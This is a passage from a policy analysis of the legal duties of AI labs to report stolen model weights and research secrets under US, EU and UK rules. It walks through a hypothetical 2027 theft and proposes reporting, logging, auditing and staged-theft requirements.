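It is unclear whether CISA's final rule on reporting cyber incidents will cover AI labs. The draft that CISA published in 2024 would have covered most large companies in sixteen sectors, including information technology, and would have counted a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident. A large lab would probably have had to report a theft of its weights. But many companies asked for a narrower rule, and the final text was not public in October, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

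For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A lab can already report a theft voluntarily, and Mascellino notes that an existing programme can protect voluntary reports from disclosure.

Labs that work for the government may have further duties. Defence contractors already have 72 hours to report intrusions affecting certain sensitive government information. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, describes upcoming rules that will give other federal contractors the same deadline. These rules protect the government's information rather than the contractor's property, so they would cover stolen weights mainly if a lab had trained the model on controlled government data.

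Britain, like the EU, requires organisations to report most breaches of personal data within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed requiring a wider range of companies, including data centres and firms that manage other companies' computers, to give a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72. It did not single out AI developers. In 2024 the government promised separate legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

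### Lying about a theft

A lab that has no duty to report a theft may still break the law by what it says. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Both laws excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith.

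These rules do not forbid a lab from staying silent about a theft. But large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with every new frontier model, so a lab hiding a theft would soon have to write about its risks. If it wrote that its protections for weights were working well, the attorney general could seek the same penalties as for failing to report an incident.

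Securities law is stricter about half-truths than about silence. A listed lab that warned investors its weights could be stolen, when they already had been, would be misleading them, as Yahoo did about its data breach. No general American law requires the victim of a theft to report it to the police, but lying to federal investigators is a crime.

### Employees who speak

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing some employees for reporting problems to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send a monthly update to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

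The protection covers only staff whose job concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. This part of SB 53 defines such incidents more broadly, to include thefts of weights that cause a loss of property. The broader definition affects which employees qualify but not what they may report. An employee must reasonably believe that the information they report shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers.

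SB 53 does not require a lab to report a theft that hurt nobody, so a security engineer who reveals that the lab hid one does not qualify for the law's whistleblower protection on that basis alone. The engineer would have to believe that the stolen model endangered the public, or that the lab had lied or ignored its own framework. The protection would not cover an engineer who went to a newspaper, as the sources on OpenAI's 2023 break-in did.

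The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, but New York's general employment law protects workers who report a violation of law or a substantial danger to public health or safety to a public body.

Anthropic gave its staff another protection when it listed its shares. Federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities violations to a supervisor or a federal agency. Anthropic employees who believe the company is hiding a material theft from investors can now make a much simpler complaint than they could under SB 53. The SEC can also pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million.

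In Europe, the AI Office runs a confidential channel for people who work with model developers, and EU law protects whistleblowers who report violations of the AI Act. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would protect workers who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time a new Congress begins in early January 2027.

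### A theft in March 2027

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model from an American lab on 1 March 2027. The lab's security staff first suspect the theft on 10 April. They confirm it on 20 April, and the executives decide the same day that it is material. Nobody is hurt, and the lab concludes that the thief took no personal data. The lab is publicly traded, sells its models in Europe, and has signed the EU code.

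| Rule | Does the lab have to report? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, because nobody is hurt | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, for the same reason | None | None |
| EU code of practice | Yes | 15 April if the first suspicion was reasonably strong, otherwise 25 April | AI Office, in confidence |
| SEC's Item 1.05 | Yes | 26 April | Investors and the public |
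| State breach laws and the GDPR | No, because no personal data is involved | None | None |
| NIS2 | Only if the lab counts as a cloud provider or similar business | Early warning by 21 April and notice by 23 April, or 11 and 13 April if the clock starts with the suspicion | National authority |
| CIRCIA | Only if the final rule is in force and covers the lab | 13 or 23 April, depending on when the lab's belief became reasonable | CISA, in confidence |

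On these dates, the public would learn of the theft no later than 56 days after it happened, and the lab would not know about it for the first 40 of those days.

The SEC's deadline is easy to postpone. If the executives decided on Tuesday 20 April that the theft was material, the company would have four business days to report it, until Monday 26 April. If they took until 20 May to decide, the deadline would become 26 May, and the SEC would have to show that the extra month was unreasonable. If they decided on 20 April but the attorney general granted every delay available without the SEC's agreement, the company could wait until 24 August.

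A lab that had signed the code but had no publicly traded shares would have to tell the AI Office about a theft in confidence, and the public might never hear of it. A lab with traded shares that had not signed would have to tell the public but might not have to tell European regulators. A private company that had not signed would have no clear duty to tell anybody. This last gap mostly concerns newer companies, because each of the five best-known American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) has either signed the relevant chapter or has publicly traded shares.

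No rule that clearly applies would require the lab to tell the US government about the theft in confidence. Unless the lab volunteered a warning or asked to delay the filing, American officials could first learn of the theft from a public filing on 26 April, which the thief could read at the same time.

The state laws would require the lab to report a death that the stolen model had helped to cause. If the lab learned of the model's role on 1 June, it would have until 4 June to report to New York and until 16 June to report to California. If more deaths seemed imminent, it would have to warn a suitable authority by 2 June.

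### If the thief takes research secrets instead

Suppose that on the same dates the intruder copies a document about a new training method but not the weights. The theft provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply, even if someone later died, because they mention only weights. A rival could use the method to build a dangerous model, and the lab that lost the method would still not have to report the theft in either state.

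The EU code might apply, since it covers a model's "associated assets" as well as its weights, but it does not define that phrase. Software for running the model probably qualifies, while a note about how to train the next model is a less clear case. The code also refers to assets taken from "secure storage", and a company chat channel would hardly count as that. A lab that chose to report would have until 15 or 25 April, as before, but it could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to.

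The SEC's rule covers any information on a company's systems, so the 26 April deadline would apply if the executives considered the theft material. They could more easily decide that it was immaterial than they could with a stolen model, which has an obvious replacement cost. The value of a few pages of research depends on whether the method works and how soon others would have found it. NIS2 is clearer for the companies it covers, because the Commission's regulation refers to trade secrets, regardless of file size.

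These rules apply only when a thief has gotten into a computer system or taken a file. A researcher who remembers the method and explains it to a new employer may be breaking a contract or trade-secret law, but the old employer has no incident to report.

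## What duties developers should have

Legislators could close the gap in present law by requiring labs to report every theft of weights, including thefts that have harmed nobody. Laws that require companies to report breaches of personal data give some idea of the likely effects. California has had such a law since 2003 and every state has had one since 2018, and researchers have measured some of the results.

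### What notification laws have achieved

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws cut identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. The study used identity thefts that people in each state reported to the FTC between 2002 and 2009. Only California had a law before 2005, and 44 more states had one by the end of 2009, so the study could compare the change in reported thefts in states that had just adopted a law with the change over the same months in states that had none. It also adjusted for population, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

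The true benefit may be somewhat larger, since people who get a breach letter may become more likely to report a theft.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) measured the effects of different provisions separately. Rules that made companies notify a state regulator cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, while the basic duty to notify customers cut them by only 3% to 5%. Where states made companies announce even breaches the companies considered low-risk, reports rose by about 5%, possibly because people who get many pointless letters stop reading them.

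Supporters of the laws also hoped that fear of bad publicity would make companies improve their security, but the evidence for this is mixed. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, examined the web server software of more than 200,000 companies. California's law made the software at companies based there 1.8% to 2.8% newer, a difference of perhaps ten days at a typical company. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that companies were more likely to increase cybersecurity investment after the laws passed. But Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. Counts of breaches are hard to interpret, because the laws also cause more breaches to be reported.

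Bad publicity after a breach may do companies little harm. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied Home Depot, an American home improvement chain that lost 56 million card numbers to hackers in 2014. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with 114 that were farther away. If customers had wanted to punish Home Depot, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business after the announcement, but there was no sign of this. The sales figures are too noisy to exclude a fall of about 15%, though the number of visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. A lab may have more to lose, because its business customers can probably change supplier more easily than a homeowner can.

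Many notices are also late or short on detail. Listed companies took a median of 37 days to disclose a breach after discovering it, according to *Cyber Breach Disclosures Still Take More Than a Month* (Dissent, 2021). In 2020, nearly every notice explained how the attack happened. By 2025, 70% did not, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026). The center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) reports that only 24% of notices gave any details of the method in the first half of 2026. A law for labs would therefore need to list what a report must contain.

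### Why warning a government is different

A data breach letter is useful when the people who receive it can respond, for example by cancelling a card or freezing their credit file. Nobody can take a similar precaution against a stolen AI model, so a letter to every citizen would do little good.

A government has more options. Besides warning other labs and looking for the thief, it can pressure a foreign state. It can also test the original model, which the lab still has, to learn what the thief can now do. If the model is good at finding weaknesses in banking software, for example, officials could help banks find and fix them first. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats, includes a scenario in which a foreign state steals model weights. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes a growing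 consensus among experts that labs should report safety information to trusted people in government and industry.

The studies of consumer laws are therefore only indirect evidence. Kesari's 10% result for telling regulators is the closest comparison, but some of that effect may come from publicity, because some states publish the reports they receive. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), 36 states require companies to report breaches to an official body and 21 publish the reports online. A confidential report about stolen weights would not publicly embarrass the lab, so its value depends mostly on what officials do with it.

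### What should trigger a report

California and New York require developers to report a theft only after the stolen model has injured or killed someone. This threshold keeps the number of reports very low and leaves little room for argument about what counts, but officials learn about the theft too late to protect the first victim.

A duty to report confirmed copying would apply sooner, but a lab with poor records might never be able to confirm copying, and so might never have to report it.

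Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would count unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone copied them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. Access is a better test than copying because a lab can often prove access from its own logs.

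Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, goes further. A developer would have to report when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that someone has stolen its weights or gained unauthorised access to them. It would also have to report attempts that had a credible chance of success, and serious incidents that only luck prevented. Moran argued that the government needs this information to act quickly when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse in early January 2027 unless the present Congress passes them.

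Nuclear regulation offers a good precedent for requiring labs to report attempted thefts as well as successful ones. American companies that hold bomb-usable material must call the regulator within an hour of discovering either. Attempts to steal a lab's weights are presumably more common than successes, and they reveal who is trying and what methods they use.

Labs could be required to report any access to their weights that they cannot explain within three days, or sooner if staff have good reason to suspect a theft. A duty to report every alarm could overwhelm the agency receiving the reports. American banks file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, and officials cannot look into most of them. If ten labs each had ten false alarms a day and reported them all, they would send 36,500 reports a year. If their staff could find an innocent explanation for 99% of those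 alarms within three days, the agency would receive only 365 reports a year, or one a day.

The duty should also cover companies that run a lab's models on their own machines, because they may see the intruder first. European privacy law already requires a company that handles personal data for another company to tell that company about a breach without undue delay. A cloud company could have the same duty to the lab, with a deadline in hours. Otherwise the cloud company could investigate for a month before telling the lab, and the lab could truthfully say that it had known nothing during that time.

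### How soon, and with what updates

Reporting a theft quickly matters even though nobody can take back the stolen weights. Thieves often store stolen data on a rented server before moving it on, and police who hear early may find the server while it still holds evidence. A prompt report could also warn other labs, since the same intruder may be inside one of them.

Early reports contain mistakes, but a law can allow for this by asking for very little at first. American banks have 36 hours to tell their regulator about a serious computer incident, and the first notice need not contain an analysis. Moran's bill gives labs seven days, or less if there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and requires further reports as the facts emerge. Seven days is reasonable for a written report but too long for a telephone call.

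The call could cover the model affected, the time of the suspicious access, any internet addresses the intruder used, and whether the intruder might still be in the network. It should take an hour to prepare.

A short reporting deadline does little if the company controls when it starts. Comparitech, a consumer research firm, describes an American waste company that suffered a ransomware attack in October 2022 and reported the data breach in December 2024. The company said its investigation had lasted until October 2024. For a theft of weights, the deadline should run from when a member of the security staff reasonably suspects one, not from when executives reach a formal conclusion.

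Deadlines also need enforcement. American health care providers have at most 60 days to announce a breach, yet they took an average of 3.4 months after a ransomware attack, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Data breaches take this long to get reported*. Construction companies took 3.6 months and utilities 3.3. These averages include the time before the victim noticed the attack, but the federal deadline does not seem to have made health care providers much faster than construction companies.

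### Who should hear first

Under Moran's bill, reports would go to the Commerce Department, which may pass them to intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Commerce has staff who understand AI models, but it can also restrict a lab's models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. A lab might talk more freely to the FBI or CISA, which can investigate the intrusion and have less power over the lab's products. Those agencies could then bring in Commerce's experts.

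An earlier draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have large developers report to both federal and state regulators, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports. State officials could then notice if the federal government was ignoring a theft, but each additional office that held a report would also give spies another place to look for it.

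Hackers could steal information that labs report, even from a federal agency. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system where chemical plants had filed their security plans. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the plans, but it could not rule out that they had seen them, and it took about five months to notify the plants. A report on stolen weights should therefore leave out anything officials do not need, such as a full description of how the lab guards its other models. Officials could read the sensitive details at the lab's offices and keep their notes offline.

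The agency could pass the intruder's addresses and tools to other labs within a day or two, without naming the victim. Labs can already share some information directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares labs' safety policies, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that have agreed to share information on threats, including unauthorised access to frontier models. It found that how they use the agreement is unclear, and it found no public sign that xAI shares such information. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Act would also renew, until 2035, a law that lets companies share cyber threat information without worrying about antitrust law.

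Securities law already sets when a publicly traded lab must tell investors about a material theft. An early, confidential call to officials would give them a chance to request that the public filing be delayed.

### When the public should hear

Early publicity could tip off a thief who is still in the network, so a lab's report should stay secret at first. For a similar reason, regulations forbid banks to tell a customer that they have reported him.

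Permanent secrecy would also be harmful, because the public could not judge whether labs or officials were doing their jobs, and a government might hide a theft that embarrassed it or that it hoped to exploit. One solution is to publish the fact of the theft after 180 days unless a named official signs a renewable order delaying publication. As a different check, Moran's bill would require Commerce to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about every report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing and within 30 days otherwise.

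The government could also publish the number of confirmed thefts every year, even when it is zero. Aviation provides a partial model. American pilots send roughly 100,000 confidential safety reports a year to NASA, which removes the names and publishes many of the reports. Removing names protects pilots because there are so many of them, but with only a handful of frontier labs, readers could often guess which one had reported a theft. An annual count would therefore protect labs better than detailed anonymous accounts.

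### Whether to include research secrets

Algorithmic secrets may be as valuable as weights, but a duty to report their theft is much harder to write. If the law covered every unpublished idea, labs would have to file a report whenever a researcher changed jobs, but leaving out all such ideas would let a lab say nothing even if a foreign state copied its entire research archive. Moran's bill lists only weights and related model files, although it lets Commerce add other incidents that could seriously harm national security or public safety.

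A narrower rule could cover only secrets that a lab had marked in advance as critical. The lab might have to mark any method that would save a competitor at least 10% of the cost of training a frontier model. On a $1 billion training run, that is at least $100 million, so it is reasonable to ask the lab to keep a list of such methods. If someone took documents or code containing a listed secret without permission, the lab would have to report it. The lab would not have to report what a former employee remembers, because it can't know that.

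Under this rule, labs might leave secrets off the list to avoid having to report their theft, and spies could use the list to choose what to steal. The lab could keep the list and send the government only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the list's text that would change if anyone edited the list. After a theft, officials could use the hash to check that the lab had not shortened its list. An auditor would still have to check occasionally whether the lab had listed its secrets honestly in the first place.

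Nobody can measure the value of a research idea precisely, so a 10% threshold would produce disputes. It would still cover the copying of a whole research archive, the case that matters most. Legislators could reasonably start with weights and add listed secrets once the reporting system works.

### Protecting labs that report

A lab will hesitate to report if officials can use the report to punish it. Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report as evidence against the lab that sent it, and no government could use the information to regulate the lab or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for dealing with risks to national security or public safety. A court could still hold the lab liable based on independently obtained facts.

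This protection seems too broad. A lab that left its weights on a badly secured server could report the theft promptly, and regulators might struggle to make it improve its security. Aviation rules are better balanced. A pilot who reports an accidental violation to NASA within ten days usually escapes a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Similarly, a lab that reported a theft promptly could avoid fines for honest mistakes, but regulators could still order it to fix its security.

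There is a little evidence that harsh penalties for the breach itself can backfire. Murciano-Goroff cites research finding that laws reduced identity theft more when they capped civil penalties, and suggests that companies under those laws may have told consumers sooner.

### Punishing concealment

Fines for hiding a theft would have to be very large to work on their own. Suppose that news of a theft would cost a lab $10 billion in market value and that a hidden theft has a 20% chance of coming out. If the law requires an immediate public announcement, a lab that complies loses $10 billion, while one that hides the theft loses an average of $2 billion plus 20% of any fine. The fine would have to exceed $40 billion to make disclosure cheaper.

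Confidential reporting would greatly reduce the fine needed. If a confidential report raised the chance of the news coming out only from 20% to 25%, reporting the theft would cost the lab an average of $2.5 billion, and a fine of that size would be enough. At the maximum of $2 million per day in Moran's bill, fines would take almost three and a half years to reach that sum. The $1 million maximum for a first violation in California and New York is far too small. A listed lab would benefit less from confidentiality because it must tell investors about a material theft anyway.

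Personal liability would probably deter executives more. Chief executives of listed American companies already have to certify their financial reports, and one who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison. Similarly, a lab's chief executive and head of security could certify to the government each year that they know of no unreported theft and that the lab has done the required searches. Saying nothing about a theft is currently much safer legally than lying about it, but under this rule executives who wanted to hide a theft would have to lie in writing.

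Employees need protection to contradict a false statement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that extending whistleblower protection to contractors and other third parties may improve accountability but costs developers more, because they may need new reporting channels. The extra cost is justified in cases of theft because outside investigators often do the forensic work, so a contractor may be the first to know what the thief took.

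### Making labs look

Every duty described so far depends on the lab noticing something. A duty to report known thefts can even discourage a lab from looking for them, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a lab has a 10% chance each year of having its model weights stolen. Good monitoring would cost $10 million a year, and discovering a theft promptly would save the lab $200 million, mostly by protecting its next model. Monitoring is then worth $20 million a year to the lab. Suppose the law also makes the lab announce any theft it discovers, which would cost it $150 million in lost business. Discovering a theft would then save the lab only $50 million, so monitoring would be worth $5 million a year, less than it costs. If the lab could instead report the theft in confidence at a cost of $20 million, monitoring would be worth $18 million a year, again more than it costs.

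Confidentiality therefore helps with detection as well as honesty, but a law should not rely on it alone. The simplest addition is a duty to keep logs of who reads the weights. A lab that kept them for three years could investigate even an unusually long intrusion. The law could treat missing logs as a violation whether or not a theft had occurred, so a lab would gain nothing by deleting them. But logs are useless if nobody reads them, and an official cannot easily tell whether a lab's staff take alarms seriously.

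Outside auditors could check more than a regulator can. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine labs' safety and security, including protection against model theft, with access to confidential records and staff. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading labs and say that the top two are not yet feasible. For now, even a good audit might not expose a lab determined to hide a theft.

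The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was following its own published framework, so a lab with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, but the lab could pay for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The Great American AI Act would make developers report potential hazards that licensed auditors discovered, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This rule is useful because it stops a lab from ignoring its auditor's findings. A thief could also steal the weights through an auditor, so auditors should inspect the logs at the lab and take no copies of the weights.

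A staged theft would test detection directly. A trusted team would place a file of random numbers, as large as a real model, among the weights and give it the same protection. The team would then try to copy the file out of the network without warning the security staff. This would measure how long detection takes without putting a real model at risk. American nuclear plants already face mock attacks at least every three years, and the EU requires important banks to let testers attack their live systems about as often.

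Staging one theft every three years would provide little evidence of a lab's chances of catching a real one. A lab that detects only 37% of thefts would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty. Catching ten out of ten staged thefts would be reasonable evidence that a lab detects at least 74%, and supporting a figure of 90% would take 29 out of 29. These figures would apply only to thefts like the staged ones. A test team cannot imitate a year of spying in two weeks, so some exercises should start with an ordinary employee's access and last for months.

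Better detection would also make a lab's silence more informative. In the earlier example, there is a 20% chance that a lab's weights have already been stolen, and the lab detects half of all thefts. If new duties led labs to disclose 90% of the thefts they detected, silence would lower the estimated chance of a past theft to about 12%. If labs also detected 90% of thefts, that chance would fall to about 4.5%.

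### One possible set of duties

The table illustrates these ideas together. The sums are rough guesses for a single lab with ten false alarms a day, and they show the scale of the cost more than the exact amount.

| Duty | Yearly cost to the lab | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs of access to weights and outgoing traffic for three years, and investigate every unexplained alarm | $5 million, mostly for ten extra security staff | More monitoring of employees |
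| Telephone one federal security agency within 24 hours of suspecting a theft, and within three days of any unexplained access to weights | $0.3 million for about 36 calls | False alarms take up officials' time |
| Send a written report within seven days and updates every four weeks | Small unless there is a theft | Spies may target the reports |
| Undergo ten staged thefts a year, some of them lasting months | $3 million | Staff lose time to false incidents |
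| Let an independent auditor check the logs, test results and list of critical secrets every year | $2 million | Another group of people with sensitive access |
| Have executives sign a yearly statement that they know of no unreported theft | Small | Cautious executives may over-report |
| Accept publication after 180 days unless an official orders a delay | Depends on the reaction of customers and investors | The thief learns that the lab knows |

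The total is a little over $10 million a year. The agency would also need $5 million a year for twenty analysts at $250,000 each. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year, twenty times that amount, for the government's AI standards centre.

To address the objection that such rules favour rich companies, the full duties could apply only to large developers as the FRONTIER Act defines them, meaning companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. For a company that spends the minimum, $10 million is about 3% of its yearly AI spending. Smaller frontier developers could have only the duties to keep logs, telephone and send reports, which would cost them far less because they have fewer machines and staff to watch. A developer that publishes its weights would have no duty to protect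 or report on them after release.

Under these rules, the lab in the March 2027 example would have to call the agency by 11 April, the day after its staff first suspected a theft. Officials would have 15 days to look for the thief and warn other labs before the public filing on 26 April. The theft would still have gone unnoticed for 40 days, and only the logs and staged thefts could shorten that delay.
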